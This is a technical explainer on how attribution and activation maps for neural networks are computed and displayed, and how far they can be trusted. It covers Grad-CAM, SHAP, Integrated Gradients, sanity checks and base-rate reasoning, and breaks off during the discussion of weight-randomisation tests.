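# How valid are interpretability visualisations of neural networks, and how often are they wrong?

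## How are attribution and activation maps made?

Interpretability visualisations are pictures that people use to study how a neural network arrives at its output. The best-known kind is the attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which colours each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, according to a score for its importance to one output of the network. A radiologist might see a chest X-ray with a red patch over the area that scored highest for "pneumonia". An activation map shows where, or for which inputs, an internal part of a network is active. Both kinds are made from calculated quantities, but people tend to draw conclusions from them about what the network relied on, which nobody has calculated. Researchers have long disputed whether those conclusions follow, and their dispute is hard to understand without knowing which quantities each picture shows.

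### Networks, scores and gradients

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable constants, its weights, which training sets by example. It works in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. The usual nonlinear function in image networks is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network as layers nested inside one another. With three layers that comes to

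f(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the input as a list of numbers, each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of constants.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and record how strongly each place matches. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer has 96 filters, each producing a map of 55 by 55. After five convolutional layers, there are 256 maps of 6 by 6. The last layers combine all of these numbers into a class score for each class, such as "dog" or "keyboard". A final softmax step turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

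From here on, f(x) is the score of the class the map is about, and xᵢ is the i-th number in the input. The gradient lists the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for every input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the class score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the derivative is about 3. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the layers, so gradient maps take very little compute.

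### Maps from gradients

The simplest map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear. Very close to one particular image, though, it behaves almost as if it were, and the weights of that local linear model are the partial derivatives. So the score of feature i is

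sᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

A colour pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest as the pixel's score. A pixel scores high if a small change to it changes the class score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input scores each feature by multiplying its value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, this score is exactly what the feature adds to the output, but in a deep network the scores need not add up to the output.

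Both formulas look only at the slope at the input, and the slope can be zero where the feature plainly made a difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input x′ that stands for "feature absent". For images they use a black picture. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

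IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input), and the factor in front is the distance that feature i travels. In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network required 100 to 1,000.

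Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal going backwards passes through a ReLU only where that ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add a further condition, that the backward signal itself be positive:

Rᵢₙ = Rₒᵤₜ if a > 0 and Rₒᵤₜ > 0, otherwise 0

where a is the forward input to the ReLU, Rₒᵤₜ is the signal arriving from the layer above and Rᵢₙ is the signal handed on to the layer below. Keeping only the condition on Rₒᵤₜ gives the "deconvolution" maps of Zeiler and Fergus. The extra condition discards everything that would lower the output, and the pictures come out much crisper. They are no longer gradients, however. Springenberg and colleagues describe the result as an "imputed version" of one.

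### Maps from altered inputs

Occlusion dispenses with derivatives. Cover part of the input, run the network again and record how far the output falls:

sₚ = f(x) − f(x with patch p covered)

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

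Covering one patch at a time misses what patches do jointly. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), covers many at once and fits a simple model to the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the image version into three steps. A segmentation algorithm cuts the image into patches, or superpixels; a program makes many variants of the image with some of the patches altered and runs the network on each; and a regression then finds the linear model g that best predicts the network's output from the list of intact patches. In symbols, LIME chooses g to minimise

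Σ over z of π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The switch zⱼ is 1 if patch j is intact and 0 if it is altered, x_z is the resulting image, π(z) gives more weight to variants close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The coefficient wⱼ sets the colour of patch j. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the original software's default settings as 50 patches and 1,000 variants, with missing patches replaced by grey.

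SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows its formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The right-hand bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i if the features arrive in random order. So φᵢ is what feature i adds on average, over all orders of arrival.

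The number of sets limits exact calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, which already means around a million sets, so SHAP software generally uses a sample of them. One common version, KernelSHAP, is a LIME-style regression with weights chosen so that its coefficients equal the Shapley values when it is fitted to all the sets. Someone also has to decide what value an absent feature takes in v(S). It might be a fixed reference value, a random draw from the data, or a draw that fits the features still present, and these choices can lead to different scores.

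### A worked example

Attribution methods can disagree even on a function with only two inputs. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, in which neither input has any effect if the other is zero. The gradient and gradient times input happen to agree at their chosen point, (1, 1), but differ at (2, 3), where the output is 6.

For the function x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, so the gradient is (3, 2). Multiplying by the inputs gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂. For Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0), the path to the input passes through the points (2t, 3t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3t, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 2, so x₁ gets a score of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ averages 1 and x₂ changes by 3, so x₂ also gets a score of 3. If the baseline is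 (2, 0) instead, x₁ doesn't change along the path, so it gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets a score of 6.

SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the inputs, with zero standing for an absent input. In either order, the first input adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each scores 3. Occlusion sets one input to zero at a time, and the output falls by 6 each time, so each input scores 6.

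| Method, applied to x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| SHAP, absent = 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion, covered = 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The input x₁ is more important than x₂ in one row, less important in another and equally important in the rest, even though the function is completely known and the arithmetic is correct.

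Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree in this example when both use zero as the reference, but they can disagree on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

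### Maps from inside the network

Class activation maps are built from a late layer, where the feature maps are small but respond to recognisable things such as heads or wheels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that sum each final feature map over the whole image and then take a weighted sum of the totals as the class score. Since the order of addition makes no difference, one can do the weighting first and leave the positions alone:

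CAM(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(u, v)

Aₖ(u, v) is the activation of feature map k at position (u, v), and wₖ is the weight that connects map k to the class. Summing the class activation map over all positions gives the class score. Most networks of the time did not have this structure, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1–2%.

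Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get the weights from gradients, averaging the derivative of the class score over all positions in each feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ over (u, v) of ∂f/∂Aₖ(u, v)

Grad-CAM(u, v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(u, v) )

where Z is the number of positions. On a network of the kind that Zhou and colleagues used, the weights match those of CAM apart from a constant factor. The ReLU is a real difference, because it deletes every region that counts against the class. (Wang and colleagues print a ReLU in their formula for CAM too; the original has none.) The result is coarse. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used it is a grid of 14 by 14, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels one score stands for a block of 16 by 16. To recover detail they also multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation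 map, a combination with the name Guided Grad-CAM.

Language models, and many recent image models, are transformers, and these contain numbers that look like a ready-made map. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image), and at each layer every token takes in information from the others in proportion to its attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √m)

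The network computes a "query" vector qᵢ and a "key" vector kⱼ, both of length m, for each token. The weight aᵢⱼ is the share of what token i receives that comes from token j, and the weights for each i add up to one. An attention map colours each token j by aᵢⱼ. A layer has several sets of these weights, and a model has many layers, so whoever makes the map must pick one set or combine them. Attention rollout, which Sarpong and Commey describe, combines layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the information each token carries forward unchanged. Neither the attention weights nor the rollout is calculated from a class score.

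### Pictures of single units

Other visualisations show what one internal part of a network, such as a unit or a feature map, responds to across many inputs. The simplest way to make one is to run a large collection of images through the network and display those that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus show the top nine for each feature map, and Springenberg and colleagues show the top ten patches. Someone still has to interpret these images. For one feature map in Zeiler and Fergus, the nine patches seem to have little in common, but the deconvolution pictures highlight the grass in the background.

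One can also manufacture the image. Simonyan and colleagues search for the picture x that maximises

f(x) − λ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily to penalise extreme ones. The search begins with a blank image and repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction of the gradient while the network's weights stay fixed. With a class score as f, the outcome is a ghostly collage of, say, dog parts. With the activation of an inner unit in place of f, it is a synthetic image that excites that unit.

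For language models, the most common pictures of this sort now come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to represent another network's activations with a few active units. In its basic form, it turns a list of activations a into h = ReLU(Wa + b), which usually has many more entries than a, and then tries to reconstruct a from h. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of h's entries, which pushes most entries to zero for any given input. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate one unit most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "names of rivers". The display then colours each word of a new text by that unit's activation and prints the label beside the text.

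### From scores to colours

Every method above produces a list of numbers, which a program must then turn into a picture. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls this step "surprisingly nuanced". The table uses an invented image with four regions, A to D, whose scores are −4, 0.5, 1 and 2. It gives the brightness of each region, from 0 to 1, under three ordinary ways of displaying those scores.

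| Display of the scores −4, 0.5, 1, 2 | A | B | C | D | Regions above 20% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative scores set to zero, then divided by the largest | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | B, C, D |
| Absolute values, divided by the largest | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | A, C, D |
| Lowest score set to 0, highest to 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 | B, C, D |

Depending on the display, region A is either invisible or the brightest part of the picture. Region B is faint in two of the displays and nearly as bright as D in the third, although its score is a quarter of D's.

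Keeping the sign of the gradient makes sense for a collection of handwritten digits where the digit is always white, because the sign carries information. For ordinary photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values, perhaps because the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. But absolute values also merge evidence for a class with evidence against it, so a viewer cannot tell them apart.

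Rescaling each map to fill the whole colour range hides how large the scores were. Multiplying every score by a thousand, for example, would produce the same picture. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and if they set the top of the scale, the map can be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile.

Thresholds also vary, so a region can be highlighted under one rule but not another. To draw a box around an object, Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20% of a map's maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues keep everything above 15%. To separate an object from its background, Simonyan and colleagues treat only the top 5% of pixels as certain to belong to the object.

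Smoothing covers two quite different operations. Stretching a Grad-CAM grid over a photograph turns 196 scores into about 50,000 coloured pixels, and the soft, rounded blobs familiar from published figures owe their outlines to interpolation between grid points. SmoothGrad, by contrast, computes new scores. It adds random noise to the image, makes a gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

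sᵢ = (1/n) · Σⱼ ∂f(x + εⱼ)/∂xᵢ

where εⱼ is the j-th sample of noise. Smilkov and colleagues introduced it because the derivative at a pixel can swing widely between two images that look identical to a person. They recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50, with noise of 5–20%. Even here the handling of signs matters. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, while the average of their absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed version.

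Some displays lay the colours over a grey copy of the image, and others multiply the scores by the pixel values. Multiplication makes the map sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge in the image can show up in the map even if the scores have no edge there. It also blanks out any pixel with the value zero. If black is zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, whatever the gradients are, even if the network recognises the ball correctly.

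Colours have no fixed meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues use red for negative scores on a retinal scan and, a page later, for positive scores on the words of a question. In the opening figure of *Grad-CAM*, red stands for a high class score in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks the evidence for the class in the occlusion panels.

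## In what sense is a map an inference from a proxy signal?

An attribution map can be computed correctly and still have a wrong caption, because the program computes one quantity and the claim is about another, which statisticians call the estimand. Grad-CAM, for example, computes a weighted sum of activations, but the reader usually wants to know how much the class score depends on each part of the image. The weighted sum is a proxy signal for that dependence, and its accuracy as a proxy varies with the network and the image. The caption often goes further than either quantity, for example by saying that the network "focused on the lesion". Going from "the score depends on this region" to "this region shows disease" requires a further inference about patients rather than the network.

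*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares what researchers want from several kinds of method with what they get. Gradients, LIME and SHAP give either the output's sensitivity near one input or a feature's contribution relative to a baseline the analyst picked. A sparse autoencoder gives the factorisation that best reconstructs the activations under a sparsity constraint. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept off a network's activations, measures whether the concept can be decoded from them. That doesn't prove the network represents the concept, though people tend to report it as proof. Overwriting an activation and running the rest of the network gives a causal effect, but only of that particular replacement.

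### What people read from one Grad-CAM picture

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, and the Grad-CAM map has a red patch over the lower right lung. The table lists some claims a reader might take from the map.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| "Feature maps that raise the score, on average over the image, are active here" | Nothing more; this is roughly what the formula computes |
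| "The network looked here" | The score depends on the pixels under the patch |
| "The network ignored the rest" | The score does not depend on any other pixels |
| "Changing this would change the answer" | A stated replacement for the patch lowers the score enough for another answer to win |
| "The network was confident" | The predicted probability is high, which the map does not display |
| "This is evidence of disease" | Among similar patients, whatever drives the score here is more common in those with pneumonia |

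Saying that a network "looked" at part of an image is a metaphor, since a convolutional network processes every pixel. Read charitably, it means that the class score depends on what lies under the highlighted patch, and Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as highlighting the regions that are important for a prediction. But Grad-CAM can also highlight regions that add nothing to the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this fault to the step that averages the gradients. Take a single feature map with two positions, both with an activation of 4, and a final layer that multiplies them by 3 and 0 and adds the results. The class score is 3 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 12, all of it from the first position. The gradients here are the two weights, which Grad-CAM averages to 1.5, so both positions get a score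 of 1.5 × 4 = 6. If the second weight were −1, the average would be 1 and both positions would get 4, even though the second would now lower the class score.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 12 and 0. They proved that in networks with a single fully connected layer after the convolutions (which takes a weighted sum of all the activations), the HiResCAM values and a constant add up to the class score.

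Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use part of its input. Its last convolutional layer produces 14 by 14 grids, and they fixed at zero every weight leading out of the bottom nine rows. As a result, the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, could not affect the output. The right class was still among the network's top five predictions 87.0% of the time, against 90.4% without the restriction. They then ran it on two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the part the network could use and another of the same kind in the strip below.

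Grad-CAM still coloured the strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how much by dividing the square root of the summed squared scores in the strip by the same quantity for the whole map. This ratio averaged about 22%. It would be 49% for a uniformly bright map, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part, but any colour in the strip is an error. The ratio was more than 50% for Eigen-CAM, a variant that doesn't use the class score.

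HiResCAM got zero in this test, but it erred in the opposite direction. It left the bottom 61% of the image dark, although the network could use more than half of that area. This happens because the overlay stretches the grid over the photograph, while each cell in a late layer draws on a wider area than the overlay gives it. The five rows of cells that the network could use drew on the top 76% of the image, but the overlay puts them over little more than the top third. So even the location of a red patch is partly an inference.

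*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) points out that the regions deleted by Grad-CAM's final ReLU may still have affected the output. It is therefore unsafe to claim that the network ignored everything outside the highlighted area. The paper also compared maps with the network's confidence. A model that told cats from dogs with 99% accuracy produced stronger "dog" activations for one picture of a cat than for a picture of a dog it had classified correctly.

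"Changing this would change the answer" predicts the result of an experiment, but the prediction is incomplete until someone specifies what replaces the patch. Replacing it with healthy lung, grey or random noise would be a different experiment each time. Grad-CAM doesn't predict the outcome of any of them, because the gradients in its formula describe very small changes to activations, not the removal of a region. Sarpong and Commey found a stronger claim in published applied papers, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. The function x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) is a counterexample. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both with a baseline of zero, give x₂ a score of 3, but raising x₂ from 3 to 4 raises the output by 2.

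A map can be perfectly faithful to the network and still not provide evidence of disease. Draelos and Carin mention a network that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens, the markers that radiographers place in the picture. A faithful map for that network would highlight the token, which is not a symptom. To find out whether red patches over the lower lung are evidence of pneumonia, one would have to compare how often they occur in patients with and without the disease. Knowing how the network works is neither necessary for that comparison nor enough to settle the question.

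### Five choices that fix the question

Many attribution maps have an unclear estimand because nobody has stated what quantity they estimate. Sarpong and Commey studied additive attributions, which aim for completeness, as Integrated Gradients does. They trace the meaning of these scores to five choices, some of which apply to each method. Software often makes these choices by default.

| Choice | Question it settles | Where it matters |
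|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What total does each layer hand back to the one before? | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

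(Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant.)

The value function is probably the least visible of these choices, and it can determine whether a feature gets any credit. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂. Suppose the two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is ½ to divide between the two features.

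If SHAP replaces the absent feature with a random draw, knowing x₂ does not change the expected output, so SHAP gives ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂. If the draw is instead conditioned on the feature still present, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Either feature alone then raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so SHAP gives each ¼.

Both results are correct. Scores from unmatched draws show which features the function uses, while scores from matched draws show which features carry information about the output. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode needs the unmatched version, but someone checking whether postcodes predict the model's decisions needs the matched one. Statisticians have recommended each for different purposes. The two coincide in general only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey observe, so "the SHAP value of x₂" is ambiguous unless the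 type of draw is specified.

Grad-CAM's scores don't sum to a difference in outputs, so it's even harder to tell what they measure.

### The comparison with brain scans

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for longer. A functional MRI scan measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises in a region a few seconds after its neurons become more active. So the familiar picture of a brain with glowing patches is also a map of a proxy signal.

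*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found signals in parts of the salmon's brain that were significantly related to the task. It ran a separate test for each small block of the scan and did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 blocks contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will pass.

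Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's apparent brain activity, but it does not address reverse inference, which is reasoning from activity in a region to the mental function behind it. An area that is active during fear may also be active during surprise or effort, so activity there does not establish fear. People reason about networks in the same way when they conclude that a unit active on pictures of dogs detects dogs, or that a red patch over a lung means the network recognised pneumonia there.

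The comparison with brain scans breaks down because researchers have better access to a network than to a brain. Blood oxygen is a noisy, indirect measure of what neurons do, while a program can read every activation in a network exactly. Researchers can also set any unit to any value and run the network again, or build a null model, such as the same network with random weights, to see what the method shows when there is nothing to find. A plain Grad-CAM map contains no measurement noise, so running it twice gives the same picture. If it highlights a strip of the image that the network cannot use, the error is not due to chance, and correcting for multiple tests will not remove it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the salmon result was the easier problem to deal with.

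### Four ways to be wrong

To separate the kinds of error, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simple model that should answer questions about the network. A question might be "What is the score if these patches are missing?" The explanation's overall error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer to q according to e)

where e is the explanation and D measures how far apart two answers are. Whoever uses the method has to settle which questions count, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure D.

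Estimation error comes from limited samples. It includes results that change with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, and failures to correct for multiple tests. LIME is susceptible to this error because it fits its coefficients to a random sample of altered images.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind has a high L(e). In the earlier example of x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with missing inputs set to zero, the output is 6 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The best additive model of those four cases, weighted equally, starts from −1.5 and adds 3 for each input present. It is off by 1.5 in every case, and more samples won't reduce that error.

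Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest L(e). The method then returns one of them, and details unrelated to the network determine which.

The estimand and the claim don't match when a method measures one thing well but the caption describes another. Examples include probes that decode a concept and captions that call a Grad-CAM map "the region the network used".

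Standard statistical methods address estimation error, and null models catch many mismatches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and demonstrates it with a tiny network.

### Two pathways to one answer

The network has an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. Which units explain the output?

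A common way to test an explanation of this kind, known as a circuit, is to set every unit outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. Keeping only A gives Y = A = X, and keeping only B gives Y = B = X, so either unit alone is always correct. Keeping both also works. Keeping neither always gives 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. Three of the four possible circuits therefore pass with no errors.

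Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the circuit with both units but leaves a tie between A and B. No other sensible preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B does not change the network.

A different experiment distinguishes between the candidate circuits. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1. The circuit with only B has no A to force, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

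| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column. Either pathway is enough to match the first two columns, so those columns alone cannot distinguish between them.

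The example is also a problem for maps made by removing one part at a time. When X is 1, setting either A or B to zero doesn't change the output, because the other unit compensates. An occlusion-style map would therefore give both units a score of zero and leave the output unexplained.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and each would have been enough. Large networks contain a lot of redundancy, and researchers have found that when they disable one component, others often compensate. In the miniature network it was obvious which units to force. In a real one, the backup pathway may operate only for some inputs. Full access to the network lets researchers run any experiment of this kind, but finding the one that exposes the backup is an unsolved problem.

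### Descriptive, causal, realist and pragmatic views

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) propose treating explanations as statistics of functions. Grad-CAM reduces a network and an image to a grid of numbers, much as a mean reduces a distribution to one number. They define a statistic of a function as anything that takes a function, a probability distribution and a data point and returns a list of numbers. This includes LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, as well as error rates and measures of fairness. On this view, a correctly computed map can't be false, any more than a correctly computed average income can. It can only lack an interpretation, by which they mean a clear relationship to some intuitive concept.

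Bordt and colleagues think that most attribution maps lack a clear interpretation. A counterfactual explanation has one because it is the nearest input that gets a different label, so it shows what would have to change in the original input. Attribution methods are supposed to identify the important features, but their results differ, so they can't all be formalising the same concept. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent. They also list interpretations that people adopt when there is no valid one, such as taking a zero score for a protected characteristic as proof that a classifier is fair.

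SHAP can be defended on the grounds that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms, and Bordt and colleagues accept arguments of that form in principle. This defence supports SHAP with a stated value function, but not the idea that SHAP measures importance as such. The axioms determine how to divide the credit only after someone has chosen a value function, which means deciding what an absent feature is, and that decision changed the scores in the example with two identical features.

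*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the descriptive view for questions about how an undisturbed network behaves, but objects that many claims are causal. For example, "this component carries out this step" is a claim about what would happen if someone altered the component. The objection is strongest for claims about a network's internal units. Altering pixels just gives the same function another input, so a statistic of the function can describe the effect. But recordings of the undisturbed network may not be enough to show the effect of altering an internal unit. In the two-pathway network, A and B always equal X, so the recordings fit "Y copies A", "Y copies B" and "Y needs both" equally well.

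A realist holds that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that the point of interpretability is to discover it. The two-pathway example doesn't refute this, since the network does have two pathways. But a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so non-identifiability is more of a problem for realists than for anyone else.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict the network's behaviour, control it or repair it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this view. People can choose which questions an explanation should answer, but how well it answers them is then a fact about the network. Judging usefulness also requires a comparison, because engineers who fix a model after looking at a map might have fixed it as quickly with a map of a random network, or with no map.

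*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes changing the networks instead, by building valid attributions into training. It attributes the gap between score and claim to ordinary training, which does not require gradients to be informative or altered inputs to resemble the data. Changing the training may be the best long-term answer, but it does not help someone interpret a map of a network that already exists.

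### Why an error rate needs a base rate

Once someone has fixed an estimand, it makes sense to ask how often a map is wrong, but the usual error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a map has 4,096 pixels (64 by 64) and the output depends on 250 of them. The method has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it highlights 80% of the pixels that matter, and a false positive rate of 10%, meaning it also highlights 10% of those that don't.

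It will correctly highlight 0.8 × 250 = 200 pixels. The other 3,846 pixels are irrelevant, and it will highlight about 385 of them. So of some 585 highlighted pixels, about 385, or 66%, are wrong. In general,

share of highlights that are wrong = F(1 − b) / [F(1 − b) + Sb]

where F is the false positive rate, S is the sensitivity and b is the base rate, the share of all pixels that matter. Here b is about 6%. The next table keeps the same method and changes only the base rate.

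| Pixels that matter, of 4,096 | Correctly highlighted | Wrongly highlighted | Share of highlights that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 405 | 91% |
| 250 | 200 | 385 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 310 | 28% |
| 2,048 | 1,638 | 205 | 11% |

The same method highlights mostly irrelevant pixels in one image and mostly relevant ones in another. In an image with 250 relevant pixels, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.6% for fewer than a tenth of the highlighted pixels to be irrelevant.

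A doctor looking at a red patch wants to know how much of it is wrong. To work that out, the doctor needs the base rate, which is the share of pixels that the network's answer depends on, and nobody knows that share for a real X-ray. A false positive rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the red area is wrong, though this is a common mistake. Bordt and colleagues describe a similar confusion over p-values, which people often take for the probability that there is no effect.

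## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

An attribution map can show what a network has learned only if a network that had learned something different would produce a different map. Researchers can check this by comparing a map from the trained network with one from a network of the same design that has learned nothing useful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and researchers have argued about the results ever since.

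### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues made a map with a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. At each step they measured how similar the new map was to the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

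For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained new networks on them. Networks trained this way can only memorise, and each one got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

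Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its top five predictions include the right answer 93.9% of the time. They randomised its weights in 17 steps. They also tested small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST), and used the same two collections for the label test.

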